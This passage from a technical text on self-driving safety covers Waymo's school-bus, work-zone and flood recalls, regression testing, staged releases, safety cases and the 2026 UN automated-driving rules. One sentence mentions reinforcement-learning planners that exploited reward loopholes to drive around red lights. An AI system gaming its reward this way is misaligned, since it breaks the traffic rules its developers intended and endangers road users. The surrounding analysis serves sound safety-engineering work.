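| Traffic-rule violations per encounter, such as stopped school buses passed per bus met | The planner's priorities are wrong, or it misreads the situation |
| Stops that the vehicle ended while the hazard was still there | A prediction is wrong, or the software lost track of the hazard |
| Trajectories that the runtime checker rejected, sorted by reason | The planner is proposing worse trajectories, even if the vehicle never drives them |
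| Road users outside their predicted range of positions | Prediction has got worse, or local driving differs from the training data |
| Wrong answers from remote assistants | Assistants cannot see the scene well enough, or the question is unclear |

Violations per encounter are more useful than violations per mile. Few school buses run in July, so school-bus violations per mile would fall every summer even if the planner stayed the same.

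The developer also needs a threshold for starting an investigation. Suppose a fleet illegally passes one stopped school bus a week on average, and an update raises the average to four. If engineers investigate every week with four or more violations, chance alone will cause about one false alarm a year at the original rate. After the update, they will have an 81% chance of detecting the increase within two weeks.

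The developer needs reports from outside the company as well as the vehicle's own logs, because if perception misses a bus's stop arm, the log will show no violation. The school bus in one Austin incident carried cameras that film passing vehicles, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

### School buses: a new prediction method and an old rule

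Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and stay stopped until those signals end. Waymo's software already handled such stops, but it also had a feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses.

According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the fault appeared with the software release of 20 August 2025. That release changed how the car predicts what other road users intend to do, and this change of input alone made an older feature dangerous. The feature moves the car out of the way of priority vehicles. With the new predictions, it sometimes wrongly judged that a waiting car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on.

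Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. The first known event was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and drove on before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found it through its own monitoring, and the car received no citation.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes an event in Atlanta on the same date. A driverless car approached the bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and down the other side. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October.

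In October, Waymo's engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent and traced the cause. On 30 October the company decided to send out a fix ahead of its normal release schedule, so that staying stopped for a bus would take priority over clearing the way. It updated the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations, all between 25 September and 14 November, and to no collisions.

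The last update came 56 days after the first known event. NHTSA estimated that the fleet drove two million miles a week, or about 16 million miles over that period. Waymo spent 38 of those days finding the cause and preparing the fix, so earlier detection could have saved more time than a faster rollout.

### Why the school bus incidents continued

Austin's school district recorded 19 incidents of Waymo cars illegally passing school buses, according to The Robot Report, including one in which a student was still in the road. The district said five occurred after Waymo had promised that an update would solve the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) dates those five to November. Waymo was updating cars until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved the old software. Developers should record the software version with every event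 so that they can tell which version was involved.

An incident on 12 January 2026 happened well after the rollout and had a different immediate cause. According to NTSB's preliminary account, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

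The November fix could not have prevented this, because the planner had stopped correctly and a human assistant's wrong answer set it moving again. A safer design would keep the car stopped while its own sensors still detect the signals, whatever the assistant answers. The NTSB is still investigating this and similar incidents and has not determined a probable cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to check whether the remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports from the regulator's filing that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after 17 November 2025. The total is confidential. Opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

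We can conclude little from the word "majority" without the incident dates. Suppose NHTSA counted 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 21 afterwards. The weekly rate fell by about 80% if those 21 were spread over the 50 weeks between the fix and the query, but if they all came before the end of January, the rate barely changed until then.

Waymo says it has improved its behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but someone has to see and report a violation before a citation is issued, and the first known event did not lead to one. The rate of violations per bus encounter, checked against the school districts' camera footage, would be much better evidence.

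Published counts of Waymo's school bus violations differ partly because they cover different things. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) gives the Austin district's count of 19 violations and six more in Atlanta. Waymo's figure of 12 covers only citations it attributes to the August software.

### Freeway work zones: the fault that came back

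Waymo had several rounds of freeway problems and fixes in 2026. The spring dates below come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The autumn dates come from two accounts of the second recall filing, Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What Waymo did |
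|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six events, cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned work zones in Phoenix | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars learn of closures and respond to them |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted freeway driving again on 19 May |
| 16 to 29 June | No event listed | Updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
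| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more closed-lane events | Released another update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed | Filed a second recall on 19 November |

Waymo said that in some of the spring events the software failed to recognise the work zone, and in others it prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard over staying out of the closed lane. The second cause is the kind of ranking error that a rulebook makes visible. The June update improved recognition, changed the priority and made the car slow down when it detected that it might be in a work zone. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one.

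The April measures dealt with closures that Waymo could learn about in advance, but they did not stop cars in May from leaving their lane and crossing the line of cones beside it. The autumn events show that the June update did not fully solve the problem either. Wilkins quotes a description of the cars as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, so failed recognition was again at least part of the cause.

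California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV cited repeated entries into active construction zones and an incident in which a Waymo tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they can handle work zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The announcement came on 17 November, by which time Waymo had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

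The second recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles, the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report of 3,871, but that is the number in the June filing. Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways while it works on a permanent remedy.

Waymo describes the recalls as standard steps in its safety process and points to its low crash rates. It also reports no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events, of which the spring and autumn filings list 24. Even if those events were independent, 24 without a collision would leave a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the chance of a collision per event. Seven of them happened on one day, so the real bound is higher. The lack of collisions is therefore weak evidence about the danger to road workers.

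On the same day as the second freeway recall, Waymo filed another over intersections where a person directs traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the recall followed a collision in which a car was obeying a police officer until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November. As with the school buses, the car needed to stay stopped while the reason for stopping remained, even when it could no longer see that reason.

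### When to narrow the operational design domain

Waymo acted fastest when a car drove into floodwater. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. Since the car had detected the hazard, the fault lay in the decision not to stop. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that this happened in San Antonio during extreme weather.

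Waymo restricted operations the same day, before it had a permanent fix for the planner. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Four days later it decided to recall 3,791 vehicles, and it was still developing the permanent fix when it filed the report in May.

A restriction is most useful when the possible harm is severe and the developer can recognise the dangerous condition in advance. Freeways are easy to exclude because they are on the map. Floods are harder to exclude because water can collect where no forecast or map predicted it. The planner therefore still needs to stop for water it detects.

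School buses run at known times, and Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools during pick-up and drop-off. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, asked the company whether it had stopped or planned to. Waymo declined the request without giving a reason, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

A pause of a few hours a day would have been a small burden compared with the danger to a child crossing the road. Waymo did have reasons for deciding against one. It had found the cause, sent out a fix and recorded no collisions, and it believed that its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers do. The case for a pause became stronger in January, when a car passed another bus for a reason the fix did not cover.

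A restriction can also move risk elsewhere. If a car avoids the freeway, it drives more miles on streets with pedestrians and cyclists. The developer should estimate that added risk but shouldn't use it to justify continuing to drive into work zones, because the developer can decline the trip instead.

Developers should decide in advance what will trigger a restriction. For a serious fault that has already had one remedy, a single recurrence is a sensible trigger. Under that rule, Waymo would have stopped driving on freeways after the first incident in October, before the others that month and in November.

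### Similar faults at other companies

Mistaken predictions have also caused other companies' planners to make bad decisions. In June 2022, a Cruise car was turning left across traffic in San Francisco when its software predicted that an oncoming car would turn into its path. The Cruise car braked partway through the turn, but the other car continued straight and hit it. Cruise temporarily stopped its cars from making such turns, then updated the software and recalled 80 vehicles.

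In March 2023, another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. The software had predicted the bus's movement from its front section, which the car's sensors could no longer detect. Cruise recalled 300 vehicles. In November 2023, it recalled 950 because of the pull-over manoeuvre in which a car had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

In April 2025, a robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, collided with a car in Las Vegas. The robotaxi had predicted that the car, which was approaching from the side, would keep moving, but the car stopped. Zoox paused its driverless service and recalled 270 vehicles. In December 2025 it filed another recall because its vehicles could cross the centre line near intersections.

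In 2022, Tesla recalled almost 54,000 cars because of a faulty requirement. Their driver-assistance software was designed to let them roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph when it detected no other traffic, so it would have passed a test against Tesla's own specification. The software is not an automated driving system (ADS), because a human driver must supervise it, but the same kind of error could occur in an ADS.

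These cases show that companies other than Waymo have had such faults too. They cannot be used to rank the companies, because the number of recalls depends on how far each fleet drives, how well the company looks for problems and how readily it reports them.

### Regression tests that would have caught the faults

A regression test repeats an earlier test after a software change to check that the behaviour is still correct. The school-bus fault shows why testing only the changed component is not enough. The August release might have predicted other road users more accurately on average and still triggered the wrong response from the feature for priority vehicles. Testing the planner with the old predictions would not have revealed the fault either. The developer therefore has to test the new prediction software and the planner together.

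In the notation used earlier for the stop sign, the school-bus requirement could be

G( b → ( (v = 0) U ¬a ) )

Here b means that the car has stopped for a school bus, v is the car's speed, and a means that the bus's lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. The car must stay stopped until those signals end. The test also has to last long enough to check this. A standard nuPlan drive ends after 15 seconds, so a car that sets off after 20 seconds, while children are still boarding, would pass.

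Similar tests can cover the other faults:

| Fault | Regression test | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Car drives past a school bus | Vary the predicted movement of the bus, including a prediction that it wants to pull away | The car stays stopped until the signals end |
| Remote assistant gives a wrong answer | Answer "No" while the stop arm is visible | The car stays stopped and asks again |
| Car enters a closed lane | Put slow traffic or debris in the open lane beside a row of cones | The car slows or stops in the open lane |
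| Car drives into floodwater | Vary the water's extent and the speed limit | The car stops before water that may be too deep |
| Car loses sight of a police officer | Hide the officer behind a passing lorry | The car keeps following the last instruction |

The work-zone test deliberately combines two hazards. The earlier example requirement for lane closures covers only a vehicle whose own lane is closed, so a planner could meet it and still cross the cones from the next lane to avoid slow traffic. A covering array that pairs each type of closure with each type of competing hazard would include this case.

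Waymo has not published its full test suite, so it may have run versions of some of these tests. If so, those versions did not cover the conditions that later caused problems on the road. Engineers should turn each new event into a test and vary its details, because a fix tuned to one recorded row of cones may fail when the cones are further apart.

### Releasing in stages and checking that a fix holds

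A staged release puts new software in a few cars before the rest of the fleet. This limits the harm from an obvious fault, but a small first stage will probably miss a rare one. In the earlier example, an update causes four school-bus violations a week across the fleet. If 5% of the cars run it for a week, there is an 82% chance that they have no violations. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would have to run it for about 15 weeks.

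Engineers can find faults in a new software release sooner by running it on recorded encounters without letting it control a car. For example, running it on thousands of recorded school-bus stops would quickly show whether it sets off where the old release waited. Each recording is reliable only until the new release makes a different decision from the old one, so engineers then need a closed-loop simulation to see what would have happened next.

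Each stage should have a minimum number of relevant encounters as well as a minimum number of days. For example, a week of driving in August provides little evidence of how the planner handles school buses if the city's school term has not started. The developer should also keep the previous version ready so that it can reverse the update if violations rise, unless the previous version has a worse fault.

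Returning to a restricted area needs the same care. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, four days before it finished updating the driverless fleet. The filing does not state whether all the returning cars had been updated, but a release procedure should require this.

Checking that a fix has held can take longer than making it. The 13 spring entries into work zones happened on three dates over 38 days, and cars that make the same mistake on the same day do not provide independent evidence. At a rate of three such dates in 38 days, Waymo would need about 38 days without an event to show with 95% confidence that the fix had reduced the frequency at all. Showing a tenfold reduction would take more than a year. These figures are rough because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, but a few weeks without an event would not be enough.

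The developer can gather evidence faster by seeking out closures on a test track, in simulation and on freeways with a safety driver on board. Waymo plans to continue freeway testing with a trained specialist in the car. The specialist may take over before the car crosses the cones, so the count of closed-lane entries could stay at zero even if the fault remains. Engineers should therefore simulate what the car would have done without each takeover and count how often it would have entered the closed lane.

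## Assembling the safety case for a planner

A planner's safety case is the developer's written explanation of why the testing, fault fixes and monitoring make the planner safe enough to release. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A planner's safety case therefore applies to one ODD, and in practice to one vehicle and one software release.

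### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "the checker rejects at least 99% of unsafe trajectories". Evidence is a test result, a proof or a record. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, if the evidence is 10,000 cut-ins handled safely in a simulator and the claim is about real roads, the argument must show that the simulated cut-ins resemble real ones.

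A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, the cut-in claim might be false because real drivers, unlike simulated ones, do not brake at once. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developer has to answer each defeater or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk.

Many industries draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN):

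| Element | Shape | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | The claim about the checker |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue separately about the planner, the checker and the fallback |
| Solution | Circle | The log of a set of track tests |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | The ODD and the software version |
| Assumption or justification | Oval | Oncoming drivers accelerate at no more than 2 m/s² |

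Hawkins and colleagues also use a small black square to mark elements that need a further argument before readers can trust them. The list of hazards is one such element, because a planner can handle every hazard on the list and still be dangerous if the list is incomplete.

### A worked argument for one manoeuvre

Suppose the ODD is two-way city streets with parked vehicles, in daylight, on dry or wet roads without ice, at up to 10 m/s. A learned planner proposes trajectories. A checker compares each one with everywhere that other road users could legally go, and a stored fallback stops the car if the checker rejects the proposal. The top claim, with an illustrative number, is:

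> When the vehicle meets a parked vehicle and oncoming traffic in this ODD, the planner, checker and fallback together cause a collision in at most 1 of 50,000 encounters.

At 5,000 such encounters per million miles, this allows 0.1 collisions per million miles. If q is the probability that the planner proposes an unsafe trajectory during an encounter, m the probability that the checker misses it, and f the probability that the fallback fails when the car needs it, then

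probability of a collision ≤ q(m + f)

With q = 1/1,000 and m = f = 1/100, the limit is 1 in 50,000. The developer can now attach evidence to each part:

| Claim | Evidence | Strength | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard list covers this manoeuvre | Analysis of each component, recorded encounters, a covering array | Moderate; weak for conditions nobody listed | An unlisted encounter, such as a cyclist passing the parked vehicle at the same time |
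| The planner proposes an unsafe trajectory in at most 1 of 1,000 encounters | 4,100 closed-loop encounters without one, on streets kept out of training | Moderate; depends on the simulated drivers | Real drivers speed up more often than simulated ones |
| The checker misses at most 1 in 100 unsafe trajectories | A proof of its rule, and 410 unsafe trajectories that it rejected | Strong for the rule, weak for its inputs | Planner and checker both rely on a detection system that missed the oncoming car |
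| The fallback fails in at most 1 of 100 uses | 410 successful stops, and worst-case computing times | Strong for the surfaces tested | A road with less grip than any of them |
| The vehicle notices when it leaves the ODD | Tests at dusk and in falling temperatures | Weak | Ice that the car detects only by braking on it |
| These claims stay true in service | Indicators with thresholds set before release | None at release; grows with mileage | A software update that makes the earlier tests irrelevant |

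The test numbers come from the rule-of-three calculation above, with 98.3% confidence in each of the three rates so that the combined figure has 95% confidence. The claim about the checker needs the most testing. If the planner makes one unsafe proposal per 1,000 encounters, collecting 410 unsafe proposals takes about 410,000 encounters. If it makes one per 10,000, collecting them takes 4.1 million. A developer can insert bad trajectories instead, as Pek did with random ones, but those may be easier for a checker to catch than the planner's own mistakes.

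The shared detection system could invalidate the safety argument. If it misses the oncoming car in 1 of 10,000 encounters and a fifth of those misses end in a collision, that alone uses up the allowance of 1 in 50,000. Tests that give the checker perfect object positions would never reveal these misses. The developer can add a second detection path with a different type of sensor, or measure m with real detections, including the missed ones. As with the two planners in *Mosaic*, multiplying separately measured failure rates would understate the risk.

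The checker's false alarms can also cause collisions. If it wrongly stops the car in 1 of 100 encounters, and 1 in 1,000 of those stops causes a rear-end collision, this adds 1 collision per 100,000 encounters, or half the allowance. The context therefore has to define when the car "causes" a collision. The case also needs a claim about progress, because a planner that waits for hours behind every parked vehicle would satisfy the top claim.

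Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby, gives names to the steps in such an argument. Chen and colleagues list five:

- Concretion makes a vague claim specific, as when "sufficiently safe" becomes 1 in 50,000.
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts.
- Calculation combines numbers, as the formula above does.
- Substitution replaces one claim with another, such as a claim about the road with one about the simulator.
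- Evidence incorporation attaches the test results.

A side claim justifies a step in the argument. The substitution above needs a side claim that the simulator is accurate enough for this manoeuvre. A reviewer should check this claim first, because an error in it affects every simulated result.

### What the frameworks require of a planner

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) cites the view that UL 4600 can be read as basing product development on the safety case, while ISO 26262 can be read as leaving the case until just before deployment. The paper adds that ISO 26262 does allow developers to revisit earlier work.

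If a team writes the claim about the checker before building the planner, it will see that the planner has to output whole trajectories. Otherwise, the team may find that its finished model outputs only the next steering command.

ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers automated driving at Level 3, where a person must take over on request, and Level 4, where the vehicle needs no such person within its ODD. According to Chen and colleagues, it builds on ISO 26262 and SOTIF and also covers monitoring, incident handling, change management and updates after release. A planner's safety case therefore has to include a procedure for deciding which tests to repeat after each change.

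ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles. Chen and colleagues describe a life cycle that addresses hazards specific to AI behaviour, the boundaries of the AI component, the quality and coverage of its data, and monitoring while it runs. The developer of a learned planner therefore has to define the model's inputs and outputs, which is easy for a planner that receives a list of objects and harder for one that starts from camera images.

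SACE, from the University of York, applies to the whole system. Three of its eight stages bear most directly on planning. In the second stage, the developer analyses the system's decisions to find hazardous scenarios, and in the third, specifies how the system must operate to avoid those hazards. The seventh covers operation outside the intended conditions, including whether the vehicle recognises the boundary of those conditions and how it reduces risk beyond it.

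SACE also lets a developer support a safety requirement with evidence from one level of the design, from the level below, or from both. For the planner claim, this evidence could come from tests of the whole vehicle, tests of the planner alone, or both. Using both is better because vehicle tests include real perception errors, while planner tests show whether the planner caused a failure.

Hawkins and colleagues leave developers to define "sufficiently safe" for themselves, manage safety in service by other means, and use AMLAS, York's companion method, for components that use machine learning.

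### Taking a learned planner through AMLAS

AMLAS follows a machine-learning component from requirements to deployment. It suits an imitation planner fairly well, because the developer has a fixed set of recordings to examine. Reinforcement learning and end-to-end models cause difficulties at every stage:

| Stage | What the developer has to show | Difficulty with reinforcement learning | Difficulty with an end-to-end model |
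|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The model's requirements follow from the vehicle's | The reward is a second specification and may contradict the first | No separate planner exists to receive the requirement |
| Data | The data suit the ODD | The planner creates its own data as it trains | The data must cover lighting and sensor conditions as well as traffic |
| Training | The design and training choices are sound | The result depends on the simulator and the other simulated drivers | Retraining can change perception and planning at once |
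| Verification | The model meets its requirements in unseen cases | The tests need traffic unlike that used in training | The tests need realistic simulated sensor data |
| Deployment | The model works safely in the vehicle | The model may depend on a checker that was active during training | The objects it reports may not explain its plan |

For the narrow street, the requirement would be at most one unsafe proposal per 1,000 encounters. Closeness to the human driver's path would be a poor substitute. If the planner is trained with reinforcement learning, the developer also has to compare the reward with each requirement to find loopholes like the one that let the Tartu planners drive around red lights.

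The data stage fits reinforcement learning worst. If the planner generates its experience as it learns, there is no dataset to inspect before training. The developer can instead examine what produces that experience, namely the simulator, the maps, the other drivers' behaviour and the range of starting situations. The developer would then record how often the planner practised each type of encounter, instead of counting recordings.

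The developer should record the random seed used in training and how it chose the final version. If it trains 20 versions and picks the one that does best on the verification tests, those tests no longer provide independent evidence. The developer needs one set of tests for choosing a version and another for verifying it.

Developers can verify a pedestrian detector on a fixed set of unseen images, but they need closed-loop tests to verify any learned planner. They should also test a planner trained by self-play with drivers that are not copies of it.

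At deployment, the developer must show that the model meets its deadlines on the vehicle's computer and works with the real perception system. Chen and colleagues also criticise AMLAS for relying on manual work and for not fully covering systems that learn during operation. Freezing the model in each release avoids the second problem, because the planner on the road is then the one the developer verified.

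Few published safety cases cover these components. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) cites two, each limited to a single component. One covers trajectory prediction in Baidu Apollo, and the other covers a reinforcement-learning component in a Quanser research vehicle.

### New patterns and what they were tried on

A safety case pattern is a reusable argument with blanks for the details of a specific system. Yu and colleagues wrote two for vision-language-action models, one for arguing that the model rejects dangerous instructions from a user and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. A model needs to do both, because it could reject every dangerous instruction by refusing all instructions, which would make it useless, or accept every safe one by obeying all instructions, even one to reverse when a pedestrian is behind the vehicle.

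To find the claims, the team extended the usual hazard analysis to also record what should happen after a safe instruction. They considered nine situations, including intersections, overtaking, U-turns and reversing. Whether an instruction is safe depends on the situation. For example, "overtake" is reasonable on the narrow street when the oncoming lane is empty, but not when a car is 50 m away.

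Yu and colleagues tried the patterns on SimLingo, a camera-based research model, in the CARLA simulator. Their top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use in a context that includes CARLA, a camera and randomly behaving traffic, so it supports no claim about real roads. They showed that the patterns can organise an argument, but did not test whether using them reveals hazards that another method would miss. A vehicle open to the public would also need patterns for ambiguous and hostile instructions, which the team plans to add.

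A runtime checker would make the vehicle's safety depend less on these patterns. When the language model wrongly agrees to a bad instruction, the vehicle can still stay safe if the checker rejects the resulting trajectory. The checker would not help with a harmful instruction whose trajectory is legal and collision-free, such as telling the car to stop where a passenger cannot get out safely.

Chen and colleagues applied their version of Assurance 2.0 to AV2.0, an end-to-end system from the British company Wayve, where one of them works. They divide the work into 15 stages across requirements, testing and service, and examine people, tools, methods, materials and organisational environment at each. At every stage, each factor also has an argument about how well the developer measured it, which makes at least 150 sub-cases.

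The published case study contains three parts of that argument:

| Part | Typical evidence | How the team would check it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and data used to set requirements | The ODD definition and a list of required behaviours | Review reports and a score for dataset quality |
| People who do the testing | CVs of test managers, developers and engineers | A check of qualifications and experience |
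| Methods used after release | Procedures for monitoring, incidents and updates | Audits against standards |

These records can show that a competent team followed a suitable process, but not how AV2.0 responds when an oncoming car accelerates. The worksheets also have no column for defeaters, which are central to Assurance 2.0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their qualitative measures are insufficient for complex evidence and plan to develop quantitative ones. A developer could use their scheme as a checklist for the process, but would need an argument like the one above to show that the driving is safe.

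### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted two sets of rules for automated driving in June 2026 (UN News, 2026). UN Regulation 185 is for countries where an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is for countries that will write its requirements into their own systems, which may work differently. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a type-approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation 185, and that a designated assessor may do so under the GTR.

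Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach suits planners because a fixed set of tests would cover few of the situations they encounter and would encourage developers to tune for those tests. The approach also depends heavily on the quality of the assessor.

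The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a US industry group, quotes several clauses from the January 2026 draft of the GTR that bear on planning:

| Clause | Wording or requirement | Question for the planner's safety case |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Drive "at least to the level of a competent and careful human driver" | Does the model driver also choose the approach speed? |
| 4.1.2.1 | "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause collisions" | When does the vehicle count as the cause? |
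| 4.1.2.6 | The ADS "shall comply with traffic rules" under the relevant local law | May the car cross a solid line to pass a parked van? |
| 4.1.3.2 | After a collision, "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent" | Can the fallback ever pull over after an impact? |

Drafting continued until June, so a developer should cite the adopted text in a safety case.

The collision clause is difficult to reconcile with a statistical argument, because it allows the vehicle to cause no collisions, while a claim of at most one collision in 50,000 encounters leaves room for an occasional one. The Alliance objects that no driving system can meet an absolute rule, given blocked sensors, stopping distances and unpredictable road users, and prefers the draft's general principle of no unreasonable risk. The clause still makes sense as a design rule, similar to Pek's definition of legal safety.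 A developer could use the checker's proof to argue that it did not deliberately allow any at-fault collision in the design, then use the statistics to show that the remaining risk is low.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a proposal from the standards body SAE that would require the manufacturer to analyse the root cause of each collision during real-world or confirmatory testing. If its system contributed to a collision, the manufacturer would also have to show how it had dealt with the causes before approval.

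Clause 3.1 does not specify which human benchmark to use. Proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers use different approaches, provided they explain how they apply the concept of a competent and careful driver. A developer could therefore choose a driver model that suits its planner. An assessor should ask for results against at least one other model, particularly where the chosen model starts at the planner's own approach speed.

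Four other parts of the rules affect the evidence for a planner.

Authorities audit how the manufacturer manages safety over the system's whole life. For a planner, an auditor could ask who may release or stop an update and how engineers decide which tests to repeat.

Manufacturers have to show that their virtual tests are credible. An amendment proposed in June, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require them to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and its limitations, such as modelling tyres as if they never slip.

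The January draft let authorities choose whether to run their own confirmatory tests. Such tests can't establish a low failure rate. If a self-driving vehicle passed a parked vehicle 20 times without failing, the 95% upper bound on its chance of failure per pass would still be about 14%. The tests are more useful for checking the simulator, if the manufacturer predicts the clearance and speed of each run beforehand and the assessor compares those predictions with the results.

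Manufacturers have to report certain events after release. The Alliance considers the draft's thresholds for medical attention and towing too broad. For a planner, they could also be too narrow, because neither would require a report when a car enters a closed freeway lane without hitting anything.

The rules will keep changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) lists March 2027 as the possible adoption date for the guidance. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

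### National law

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority approves a safety case before release. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that once the forum establishes a global technical regulation, each country in the agreement is expected to start incorporating all or part of it, or to explain in writing why it cannot. According to GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA asked on 31 July 2026 for comments on new guidance that may include chapters on safety cases and work zones. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027. Guidance does not bind manufacturers as a standard does, though states can impose their own conditions, as California did when it barred Waymo from freeways.

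In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to obtain type approval for the driving system. Approval authorities or their technical services assess the system against detailed specifications. A 2026 amendment added separate specifications for automated valet parking (EUR-Lex).

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a national authorisation scheme and requires safety principles that aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. The UN rules set almost the same standard, so a developer may be able to use much of the same driving evidence for both, but has to show that the planner follows British traffic law.

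China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. If the person in a Level 3 vehicle fails to take over, the system must be able to change lanes and aim for a safe stop at the roadside. If a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe, it must at least stop in its lane. A planner whose only fallback is to brake in its lane would not meet this requirement. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told a UN meeting that the national rules build on the draft GTR with more detailed provisions.

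### Confirmation bias and paperwork

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Loba and colleagues describe how teams that collect evidence before they write the argument build it around whatever they have, and note that this bias has led to severe incidents in aviation. An official review of the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, in which 14 people died, found that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise because those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

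A team whose planner has an excellent nuPlan score might similarly claim that it drives safely in the city, without noticing that the score does not cover red lights. The procedure that Yu and colleagues propose carries a similar risk because it searches the system's documents for evidence supporting each lowest-level claim but has no separate step to look for evidence against it.

Chen and colleagues, citing a critique by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, explain that GSN diagrams show how an argument fits together but give little help in judging whether its evidence is good enough. Engineers sometimes draw the diagrams to justify decisions they have already made.

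One response is independent review, which the January draft of the GTR included. The Alliance points out that the draft left unclear whether reviewers must come from outside the company and what qualifications they need. It wants to allow internal reviewers with enough organisational separation, which would protect trade secrets. Internal reviewers also know the software better, but they need the authority to delay a release as well as this separation. Someone outside the company should at least check the top claim, the definition of a collision's cause and a sample of raw test logs.

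Written defeaters also help, as long as someone other than the claim's author writes some of them and each leads to a test, a design change or an accepted risk. US law may discourage companies from writing them down. The Alliance warns that courts could use safety documents against manufacturers and asks for protection of internal analyses. Loba and colleagues, most of whom work in Germany, expect a sound argument to reduce legal risk because it shows that the company followed the state of the art. Both could be right, since whether a list of defeaters helps or harms a company depends on whether the company dealt with them.

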